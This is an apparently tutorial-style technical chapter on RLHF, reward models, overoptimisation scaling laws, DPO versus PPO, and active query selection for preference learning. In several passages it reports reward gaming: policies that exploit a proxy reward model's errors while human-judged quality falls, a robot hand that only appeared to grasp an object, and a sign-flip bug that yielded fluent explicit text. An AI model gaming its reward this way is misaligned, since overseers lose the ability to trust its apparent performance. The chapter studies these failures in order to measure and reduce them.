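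### A reward that keeps the model close to its starting point

For language models, Ziegler and colleagues added a second term to the reward, which most later RLHF work kept:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the response's probability under the current policy, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the original language model. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm of π/ρ is 2.3, and the response loses 2.3β of its reward. If training has made it less likely, the logarithm is negative and the response gains reward. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the original model, so β controls how strongly the reward penalises moving away from that model.

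The penalty serves three purposes. It encourages the policy to keep some variety, because a policy that always gives the same response is far from the original. It also keeps the policy's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. Finally, it covers parts of the task that the labellers weren't asked to judge. In the story experiments, people judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

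The best policy for this reward has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose a prompt has only two responses. The original model ρ gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. Training raises the second response's optimal probability to 0.12 with β at 10, 0.45 with β at 1 and 0.86 with β at 0.5. At the optimum with β at 1, the score minus the penalty is 0.49 for both responses, so moving probability from one to the other gains nothing. A response with no probability under ρ can never appear, however high its score. DPO starts from the same formula used to calculate these optimal probabilities.

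A coding error showed how important the penalty is. The error reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have led to gibberish, but the penalty still held the model close to natural language. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the reversed reward favoured it. While the team was asleep, the model learned to write fluent sexually explicit text in reply to any prompt.

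### From cheerful stories to InstructGPT

Ziegler and colleagues worked with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and showed labellers four outputs at a time so that they read each prompt only once. People preferred the cheerful continuations of a model trained with 5,000 labels to the original model's 88% of the time. They preferred them 77% of the time when the alternative came from a model trained against an automatic sentiment classifier instead of human judgements.

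Summaries went less well. With 60,000 labels, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet people preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Copying is the easiest way to be accurate, and copied text is quick to check, so labellers in a hurry may have favoured it. The reward model had learned to match the labellers' choices, which did not reflect what the researchers wanted. Taking the first three sentences of the post did slightly better than the trained model.

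Stiennon and colleagues put most of their effort into the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their agreement with the researchers. This agreement reached 77%, compared with 73% among the researchers themselves. People then preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained using these labels to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries, but people still preferred those from the team's 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time after a correction for length. The labelling took thousands of hours, so the 2017 costs of $36 for people and $25 for computers no longer applied.

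The InstructGPT project extended the method to whatever tasks customers requested. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how 40 contractors wrote example answers for some of about 13,000 training prompts and ranked model outputs for 33,000. The policy then trained on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. People preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The training also made the models worse at some standard language tasks, such as translating from French. Mixing in more of the original training on ordinary text removed most of this loss without reducing labellers' preference for the models' answers.

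### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Different rewards can fit the same answers equally well and still lead to different behaviour. The weights for height and rotation were a small example, and a neural network can fit the same answers in far more ways. If every clip of a good jump shows both the crouch and the take-off, the comparisons determine only the total reward for the two, and the model may assign all of it to the crouch. If good summaries in the data also tend to be long, we can't tell from the data whether people liked the content or the length.

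Reward models that fit the labels well give similar scores while the policy behaves much as it did in the labelled clips, so it hardly matters there which one is used. But training pushes the policy away from that behaviour and towards whatever the chosen reward model scores highly. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained a series of summarisation policies with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the initial policy. People liked the summaries better at first. Then the predicted reward kept rising while people's preference fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement.

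### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline without paying for human labels. They used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and used the gold model's scores to check whether each policy had really improved.

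They increased the optimisation in two ways. One was reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold score follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β now stand for constants fitted to the results, and this β has nothing to do with the penalty. α describes the early gain and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or about the best of 1,400 responses. At d = 5, the gold score is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results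 up to 60,000.

Random error alone would not produce such a peak. If the proxy is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, the gold score keeps rising by half as much as the proxy. The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy produces outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on answers of moderate length might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

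Larger reward models declined more slowly. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same comparisons four times did not help. A larger policy gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

Surprisingly, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so it worked about as well as stopping the training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. They also calculated that if k rounds of fresh labelling divide the distance d equally and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The formula agrees with the results in Pong, where labels from the start of training went out of date.

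A gold reward model is still a model, and it may make some of the same errors as its proxies. The set-up also leaves out cases where people judge wrongly, such as the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. In their idealised model, the largest possible gain grows as

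√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. Moving further than about log M risks optimising the proxy's errors, and stopping earlier wastes some of what people have said. The logarithm makes labels expensive. If every labelled response could serve as an answer to the prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on the gain by less than 40%.

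Results with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion fitted this shape well, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, it fitted hardly better than a plain log M. The theory assumes that the choice of pairs to compare does not depend on knowledge of the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work, so their ceiling does not rule out larger gains from choosing pairs well.

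Overoptimisation also occurs in direct methods, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods follow the same formula as reinforcement learning, with a language model's judgements in place of the gold score.

### Reward models in 2026

Learned reward models no longer dominate this stage of training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes it as standard to run reinforcement learning on rewards from automatic checks or from grading against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends automatic checks wherever a task allows them, because they give the same score every time, cost almost nothing and have fewer errors for the policy to exploit.

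*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an NVIDIA language model trained with both kinds of reward. The main stage uses automatically checked rewards from many kinds of task, the second covers software engineering, and the third uses RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and deals with users. The reward model can now be very large, as in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which uses a 235-billion-parameter language model to compare every pair of responses to a prompt, with adjustments for length. When that team applied RLHF both with and without step-by-step reasoning, the model followed instructions so much worse that they could not fully recover the gains from the earlier stage, and they therefore used RLHF only in the reasoning mode.

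Reward models may be good for more than tone. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained copies of a language model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward:

| Training | Competition-style maths (MATH500) | Hardest maths (AIME) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
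| Maths prompts, automatic check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |

Training against the reward model on chat prompts improved ordinary maths about as much as training with automatic answer checks, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Automatic checks gave the best results on the hardest problems. However, they led to much lower conversation scores, and switching from maths to more varied checkable questions raised the score only to 35.1. Another language model judged the conversations, so some of the difference may reflect preferences it shares with the reward model. The gap remained on a second test that discounts length and formatting. Yin and colleagues used small models and short training runs, and set the KL penalty to zero throughout.

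Rubrics now compete with trained reward models even on open-ended tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) presents a method that generates a rubric for each prompt in advance, along with small programs that check firm requirements. A separate overall score covers qualities that the rubric and programs miss. The method uses no human preference labels and no specially trained reward model.

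## The return of direct optimisation in language models

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the KL-penalised reward that Ziegler and colleagues had used. The formula for the best policy under that reward can be inverted to calculate the reward for which a given policy is best. Training can therefore fit the reward to the comparisons by adjusting the policy.

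### From the best policy to a loss

Written out in full, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

As before, ρ is the original model, which papers on DPO call the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example with two responses and β at 1, Z is 0.9 + 0.1 × e², or about 1.64. A real prompt has too many possible responses to compute this sum, so the formula is of little use for calculating the best policy.

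Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. If a person preferred A to B, the difference is

m = β log(π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / ρ(B|x))

and the predicted chance of that answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). Putting this into the cross-entropy loss gives

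Loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−m))

where the sum runs over all the pairs. A language model can compute every probability in this formula directly. DPO starts with π equal to ρ and lowers the loss by gradient descent, as in any classification problem.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training changes the log-probabilities of one pair as follows:

| Response | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
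| A (preferred) | −40 | −37 | +3 |
| B (rejected) | −38 | −45 | −7 |

Before training, m is 0, the predicted preference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. After training, m is 0.1 × (3 + 7) = 1, the predicted preference is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. A reward model would give the same predicted preference and loss for a gap of 1.

Each update makes A more probable and B less probable. As with a reward model, answers that the model already predicts have less effect, so the weight of this pair falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

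### The reward inside the policy

DPO still has an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), which is 0.3 for A and −0.7 for B in the example. This is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. That amount affects neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. One can also calculate the implicit reward of a response that nobody has judged, but ordinary DPO never does this during training.

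Wilson and colleagues' method is the closest of the early direct methods to DPO. It also calculates how probable each human answer would be under a given policy, but it needs a hand-chosen distance between runs, whereas DPO uses the policy's own probabilities. It also keeps a probability distribution over policies, which was feasible with at most 100 parameters, while DPO looks for a single policy with billions. Policy iteration and racing needed new judgements each time the policy changed, but DPO can learn from a fixed set of pairs. However, DPO adopts the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that every response has a score, so it can't represent the incomparable cancer treatments in Fürnkranz and colleagues' experiment, or policies that beat each other in a cycle.

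### One stage instead of two

Most RLHF at the time used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO needs a policy, a reference model, a reward model and usually a value model, which predicts the reward that an unfinished response will earn. The policy also has to generate new responses throughout training, which is slow. DPO needs only the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that one pass through 378,301 pairs took 8.6 hours on two H100 processors for a model with a billion parameters.

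The first results suggested that this simplicity did not reduce performance. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On Reddit posts, OpenAI's GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

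The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The one PPO model that the team tested did no better than the base model, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled responses, as a stand-in for what PPO could achieve. DPO did about as well or better.

### Responses that nobody compared

The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0, and the data consist of one comparison, in which the first response was preferred to the second. The loss reaches its minimum once the policy gives the second response a probability of 0, however it divides the remaining probability between the other two. A policy that gives the third response 90% of the time therefore has the same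 loss as one that always gives the first.

A reward model trained on the same comparison would also have no data on the third response, and might score it highly. But reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy and penalises any that are improbable under the reference model, so the policy would never end up favouring this one. DPO applies the penalty only through the responses in the comparison pairs. The example is extreme, since a real language model gives every response some probability. Still, Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by fitting a reward model and maximising it also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise this loss.

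In the worked pair, suppose A's log-probability falls from −40 to −45 and B's from −38 to −53. The margin m is again 1 and the loss again 0.31, although both responses have become less probable and other responses have gained probability. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed that the preferred responses in their data became less probable during training, most clearly when they trained on a fixed set of pairs.

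The loss can also fall while the model still favours the worse response. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response, A, a log-probability 12 lower than B's, perhaps because A is much longer. Training that narrows the gap to 2 brings the loss down to 0.31, but B is still about seven times (e²) as probable as A. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the reference model is good enough to rule out such cases. They propose adding a constraint that pushes the model to make the preferred response more probable than the other.

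Their criticism also applies to RLHF. If the true reward gap is 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty also leaves B seven times as probable. Yang and colleagues accept this, but regard it as the compromise between reward and penalty that RLHF is meant to make. Still, the example shows that a falling DPO loss is poor evidence that a model has learned to give the answers people prefer.

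### DPO against PPO on the same data

Xu and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had used badly tuned versions of PPO. On introductory programming problems, a basic version with small batches reduced a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches, normalised rewards and a reference model that slowly followed the policy, the rate rose to 44.4%. These results support PPO as a method, but also the complaint that it is hard to use.

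With these settings, PPO did better than DPO on every task. GPT-4 rated PPO's reply better in 42% of general conversations, DPO's better in 30%, and the rest as ties. The gap was larger when the starting model had not been trained on text like that in the preference pairs. On a safety dataset, PPO produced safe replies 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. First fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the dataset raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own responses, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%, but the replies were much less helpful than PPO's.

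On harder competition programming problems, the starting model solved 15.2%, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO reduced it to zero and produced meaningless code. However, PPO's reward came from running the programs against test cases, so these results provide little evidence about the value of a reward model fitted to human judgements.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods more closely. Each run started from the same 13-billion-parameter model and used the same preference comparisons, either to train the model with DPO or to fit a reward model for PPO. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill. The model scored 56.8 before this training.

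| Source of the comparisons | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange (votes on a question site) | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers' choices) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF (paid labellers) | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar (language models' judgements) | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback (language models' judgements) | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, a small but statistically significant lead. The choice of data mattered more: across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. PPO's lead was largest in coding (2.9 points) and safety (2.3), but it trailed DPO by 2.5 points in truthfulness. The safety lead came almost entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO made the model much less safe. On three of the other four datasets, PPO was slightly behind DPO in safety.

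A reward model also allows training on unlabelled prompts. When Ivison and colleagues used a larger, 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from a set of school maths problems, the policy's accuracy on such problems rose from 46% to 62%. Using the same reward model with the usual prompts raised the overall average by only 0.6 points.

### Fresh responses with the DPO loss

PPO differs from DPO in two ways, since it uses a reward model and also trains on the policy's own latest responses. *Online DPO* keeps DPO's loss but trains on fresh responses. As Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, set it out, each round has three steps:

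1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A program selects pairs from these responses, and a judge chooses the better of each pair.
3. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, and the next round begins.

The judge can be a person, another language model or a reward model. With a reward model as judge, the method is no longer strictly direct, though it avoids PPO's value model.

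Tang and colleagues used this kind of training to isolate the effect of fresh responses. Their method was a close relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. An 11-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled all the original response pairs. Offline training used these pairs directly. Online training used them to fit a smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's new responses, so online training received no additional gold labels. It still reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

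They then tested several explanations. One was that the online policy simply saw a wider range of responses, so they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little, except on Chatbot Arena data. Using larger policies, or training offline on pairs written by an already well-trained online policy, also helped little. Pairs generated by the starting model itself did help, presumably because they were close to what the policy would write at the start of training.

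The preference models also judged responses more accurately than the offline policies did with their implicit rewards. But the offline policies that judged most accurately did not write the best responses. Tang and colleagues concluded that training on the policy's current responses matters in itself. Their experiments used fairly small models and a gold model instead of people.

### Why a reward model can still help

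The advantage of online training is puzzling when the reward model is trained on the same labels that direct optimisation uses. Fitting a reward model cannot add information about what people want, and neither can sampling more responses for it to score. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that fitting a policy directly to the comparisons can give the same policy as fitting a reward model to them and then finding the best policy for that reward. The result, which is another form of the DPO derivation, holds if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that policies can represent implicitly, and if training finds the true optimum.

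Their experiments on summarising Reddit posts came close to these conditions. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint, had nearly the same architecture and trained on the same data. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. Online and ordinary DPO used the same loss, settings and number of updates, but online DPO's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher across datasets of different sizes. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained on the original pairs with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

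Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a response is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to score a finished summary. DPO builds its score from the probability of every word, so the network has to learn how each word affects how the summary could turn out, which is as hard as learning to write it. With limited data, a network may learn the simpler scoring rule more accurately. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, rather than all policies.

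Several results fit this explanation. On held-out comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted the winner more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. They were also better at picking the best of many new summaries, and reward models much smaller than the policy did this about as well as large ones. Adding nearly three times as many prompts to online DPO hardly helped, which counts against the idea that more generated data alone is enough.

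If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when writing is as easy as judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, and online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by at most about one percentage point. They then defined the better summary as the one that shared more words, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. Judging by this measure requires the human-written summary, and a model that had it could copy it. In this test, online DPO gave no improvement over ordinary DPO.

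These tests are well chosen, but they use variations on one task, and GPT-4o made many of the judgements. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. If it is right, the gap should also vanish with enough comparisons, but they saw no sign of this in their data. They put less weight on fresh responses than Tang and colleagues do. Both accounts could be partly right, since a reward model may learn more from the labels, and fresh responses may be a good way to pass on what it has learned.

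### DPO and reward models in 2026

More recent comparisons have not produced a clear winner. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports results for two language models trained on HH-RLHF with either DPO or a reward. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that each trained model won against its original version.

| Model | Starting point | DPO | Training against a reward |
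|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original version | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen | After supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma | Original version | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma | After supervised fine-tuning | 54.2% | 75.9% |

DPO came out ahead in only one case, and most of the improvement there came from fine-tuning, which had already brought Qwen to 79.0% by itself. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO's performance depends on how well the starting model matches the data. The evaluation did not compare the trained models directly with each other, and many comparisons ended in ties.

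The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also concludes that RLHF has more potential than DPO, because an explicit reward model can generalise to new responses, but that DPO is easier to implement and needs less memory. For online training, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, 2026) found that their attempts without a reward model could not compete with those that used one.

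Developers of open models often use DPO as one stage among several. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights and training data of its OLMo models. According to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. OLMo 3 Instruct also has a DPO stage, and *GAW-PO* (2026) uses about 209,000 preference pairs from that stage, 80% of the original set. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another open model that goes through DPO after supervised fine-tuning.

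DPO can also come after reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model with 70 billion parameters that is trained with reinforcement learning, then DPO on a fixed set of pairs, and then online DPO, which reuses the prompts from the fixed set but discards the responses. A different method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, then aligns the model with the project's own charter. DPO has become common without replacing reinforcement learning, and some developers use both on the same model.

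### Choosing questions without a reward model

An algorithm that selects its own queries needs a way to estimate which answers would be most informative. DPO provides the margin m, which *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls the implicit reward difference. The margin requires little computation for any new pair and predicts which response a person would choose.

However, the margin doesn't measure how much the model has learned about the pair. A margin near 0 can mean that people disagree, as they might over two equally good jokes. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and asking more people would confirm the split but not remove it. It can also mean that the model was trained on too few similar comparisons. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more answers can reduce, and it is usually the better reason to ask. At the start of DPO, the policy and the reference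 model are identical, so m is 0 for every pair and gives no basis for choosing which pairs to ask about.

Large margins are hard to interpret too. Most pairs have only one label, and the loss always falls a little further as m grows, so a large margin may come from long training on a few labels rather than from strong evidence. The variety of the policy's responses is also an imperfect guide, because a model can write many different responses to a prompt and still predict exactly which ones people like. Oh and colleagues combined this measure with the margin and found no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random.

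Christiano and colleagues estimated epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among three reward networks. Doing the same with DPO would mean training several complete policies and comparing their margins, which takes a lot of compute when each policy is a large language model. A reward model can do this with less compute by sharing one large network among several small output layers, each giving its own score, as Asghari and colleagues did.

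## Choosing which comparison to ask for: robotics and simulated control

A set of 300 recorded trajectories contains 44,850 possible pairs, and a person will only ever compare a small share of them. Active querying methods choose that share by repeating four steps:

1. Generate candidate queries, usually pairs of trajectories or segments.
2. Score each candidate by how useful its answer is likely to be. Researchers call the scoring rule an *acquisition function*.
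3. Send the candidate with the highest score to a person.
4. Update the reward model with the answer, and go back to step 1.

Most of these methods optimise only the next question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) points out that finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general. Doing so for a large set of candidates would therefore take far too much computation.

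### Uncertainty that an answer can reduce

A good acquisition function has to separate aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the answers themselves, from epistemic uncertainty, which more answers can reduce.

An ensemble of reward models gives an estimate of both. Suppose three models have trained on the same comparisons, and each predicts the chance p that a person will prefer clip A to clip B. The unpredictability of the answer is its *entropy*:

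H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The table compares three pairs of clips.

| Pair of clips | Predictions | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of the predictions | Difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good jumps | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
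| An ordinary jump and an unfamiliar one | 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 | 0.107 |
| A jump and a fall | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 |

For the equally good jumps, every model predicts a probability of 0.5. The average entropy is at its maximum, but the models agree, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. For the unfamiliar jump, the average prediction is also 0.5, but two of the models make fairly confident but opposite predictions. The entropy of the average prediction is therefore 0.245 nats higher than the average entropy of the individual predictions, and this difference is the epistemic uncertainty.

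An answer about the unfamiliar jump would show which model to trust. If the three models start out equally probable and the person picks A, then by Bayes' rule the model that predicted 0.9 rises in probability from 0.33 to 0.60, and the model that predicted 0.1 falls to 0.07. An answer about the equally good jumps would leave all three at 0.33.

These estimates depend on the quality of the ensemble. Models with the same design and training data can make the same mistake about clips unlike any they have trained on. Their agreement is then mistaken for knowledge, so the pair of clips gets a low score even though an answer would help.

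### Entropy, disagreement and information gain

Three common acquisition functions need only the models' predictions. If pᵢ is the prediction of one model and p̄ the average over all of them, the scores are

entropy: H(p̄)

disagreement: the average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

information gain: H(p̄) − the average of H(pᵢ)

Entropy gives the same score to a comparison between two equally good jumps and a comparison involving an unfamiliar jump, so it can waste questions on pairs where the person has no real preference. Disagreement between reward models, which Christiano and colleagues used, and information gain both avoid this.

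When the predictions lie close together, information gain is roughly their variance divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄). It therefore gives extra weight to disagreement about answers that look nearly certain. Predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 have a variance of 0.036 and an information gain of 0.087 nats. Predictions of 0.7, 0.99 and 0.99 have a lower variance, 0.019, but a higher information gain, 0.099 nats, so the two rules would choose different pairs.

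Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe a cruder measure of disagreement that only counts votes. If a share v of the models predicts that A will win, the score is v(1 − v). Predicted probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 score the same as 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01, even though the first three models hardly differ.

### Volume removal, and why identical clips can win

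*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) chose questions by *volume removal*, which aims to rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible with each answer. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and the method keeps a probability distribution over the possible weights. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by how likely that answer would be if those weights were correct. Without rescaling, the total probability drops below 1, and the drop is the volume removed.

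If the person picks A, the total falls from 1 to p̄, and if the person picks B, it falls to 1 − p̄. Averaged over the two answers, the volume removed is

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

The method of Sadigh and colleagues also generates its own queries. It searches for the highest-scoring pair of new trajectories that obey the dynamics of the robot and its surroundings. In a simulated driving task, it found the desired reward faster than methods that did not select their queries or did not generate new ones. Generated queries can show behaviour that was never recorded, but computing them requires a model of how the robot and everything around it will move.

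Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same clip twice is an optimal query under volume removal, although the answer can teach the robot nothing. For two clips, the score 2p̄(1 − p̄) is at most one half, which it reaches when p̄ is 0.5. If the clips are identical, every set of weights predicts 0.5, so the score is at its maximum. Because the score depends only on the average prediction, it ranks pairs of clips exactly as entropy does and, like entropy, can favour pairs for which the person's answer would be random.

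Volume removal has worked in practice because the search for the best query is imperfect. It usually stops at a different pair that scores better than its close neighbours and may be informative. But the two options in that pair can still be too similar for a person to judge. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half leads to asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

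They recommend information gain instead, which gives identical clips the lowest possible score and takes about as much computation as volume removal. In simulations of four robot tasks with 100 different simulated users, information gain learned the users' weights faster. Allowing "about equal" as an answer stops identical clips from being optimal under volume removal, but information gain still learned faster.

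Bıyık and colleagues also tested both rules with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the driving and throwing tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. The groups were small, but this is one of the few tests in which people other than the researchers judged what the robot had learned from the chosen questions.

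Information gain also comes with a guarantee for choosing questions by looking only one ahead. If the candidate questions form a finite set, picking the most informative one each time yields at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information from the best possible sequence, using ln(1/ε) times as many questions as that sequence. Getting 90% of the information might therefore take up to 2.3 times as many questions.

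Under the same theory, each question carries a penalty, such as for the time it takes to answer, and the robot should stop asking once no question's information gain exceeds its penalty. Waiting for a better question is pointless, because answers already given can only reduce the expected value of the remaining questions.

### Looking for the best behaviour

Some methods look for behaviour that could be better than anything seen so far. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) had an expert rate only some of a robot's attempts to grasp an object, one at a time instead of in pairs. The reward they learned also worked on a similar task. Rating single attempts makes the problem resemble Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the highest value of a function that takes a lot of effort to measure.

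A standard acquisition function in that field is *expected improvement*:

E[max(0, R − R_best)]

where R is the unknown rating of a candidate and R_best is the best rating so far. Suppose that the best attempt has a rating of 5. A candidate that will almost certainly get 5.5 has an expected improvement of 0.5. A candidate whose rating is normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.8, so it comes first despite its lower average. The expected utility of selection, which Akrour's group used in 2012, applies much the same idea to comparisons.

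In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) compared several such rules and proposed *expected policy divergence*. For each candidate query, the algorithm updates the policy for each possible answer and measures how far the policy would move. It then selects the query with the largest expected change. They tried it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

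Updating the policy for every possible answer to every candidate question takes a lot of computation, and a large change in the policy isn't necessarily an improvement. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) reports better policies in small grid worlds from a rule that estimates which answers would help to choose between good policies.

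### Asking only what matters for the policy

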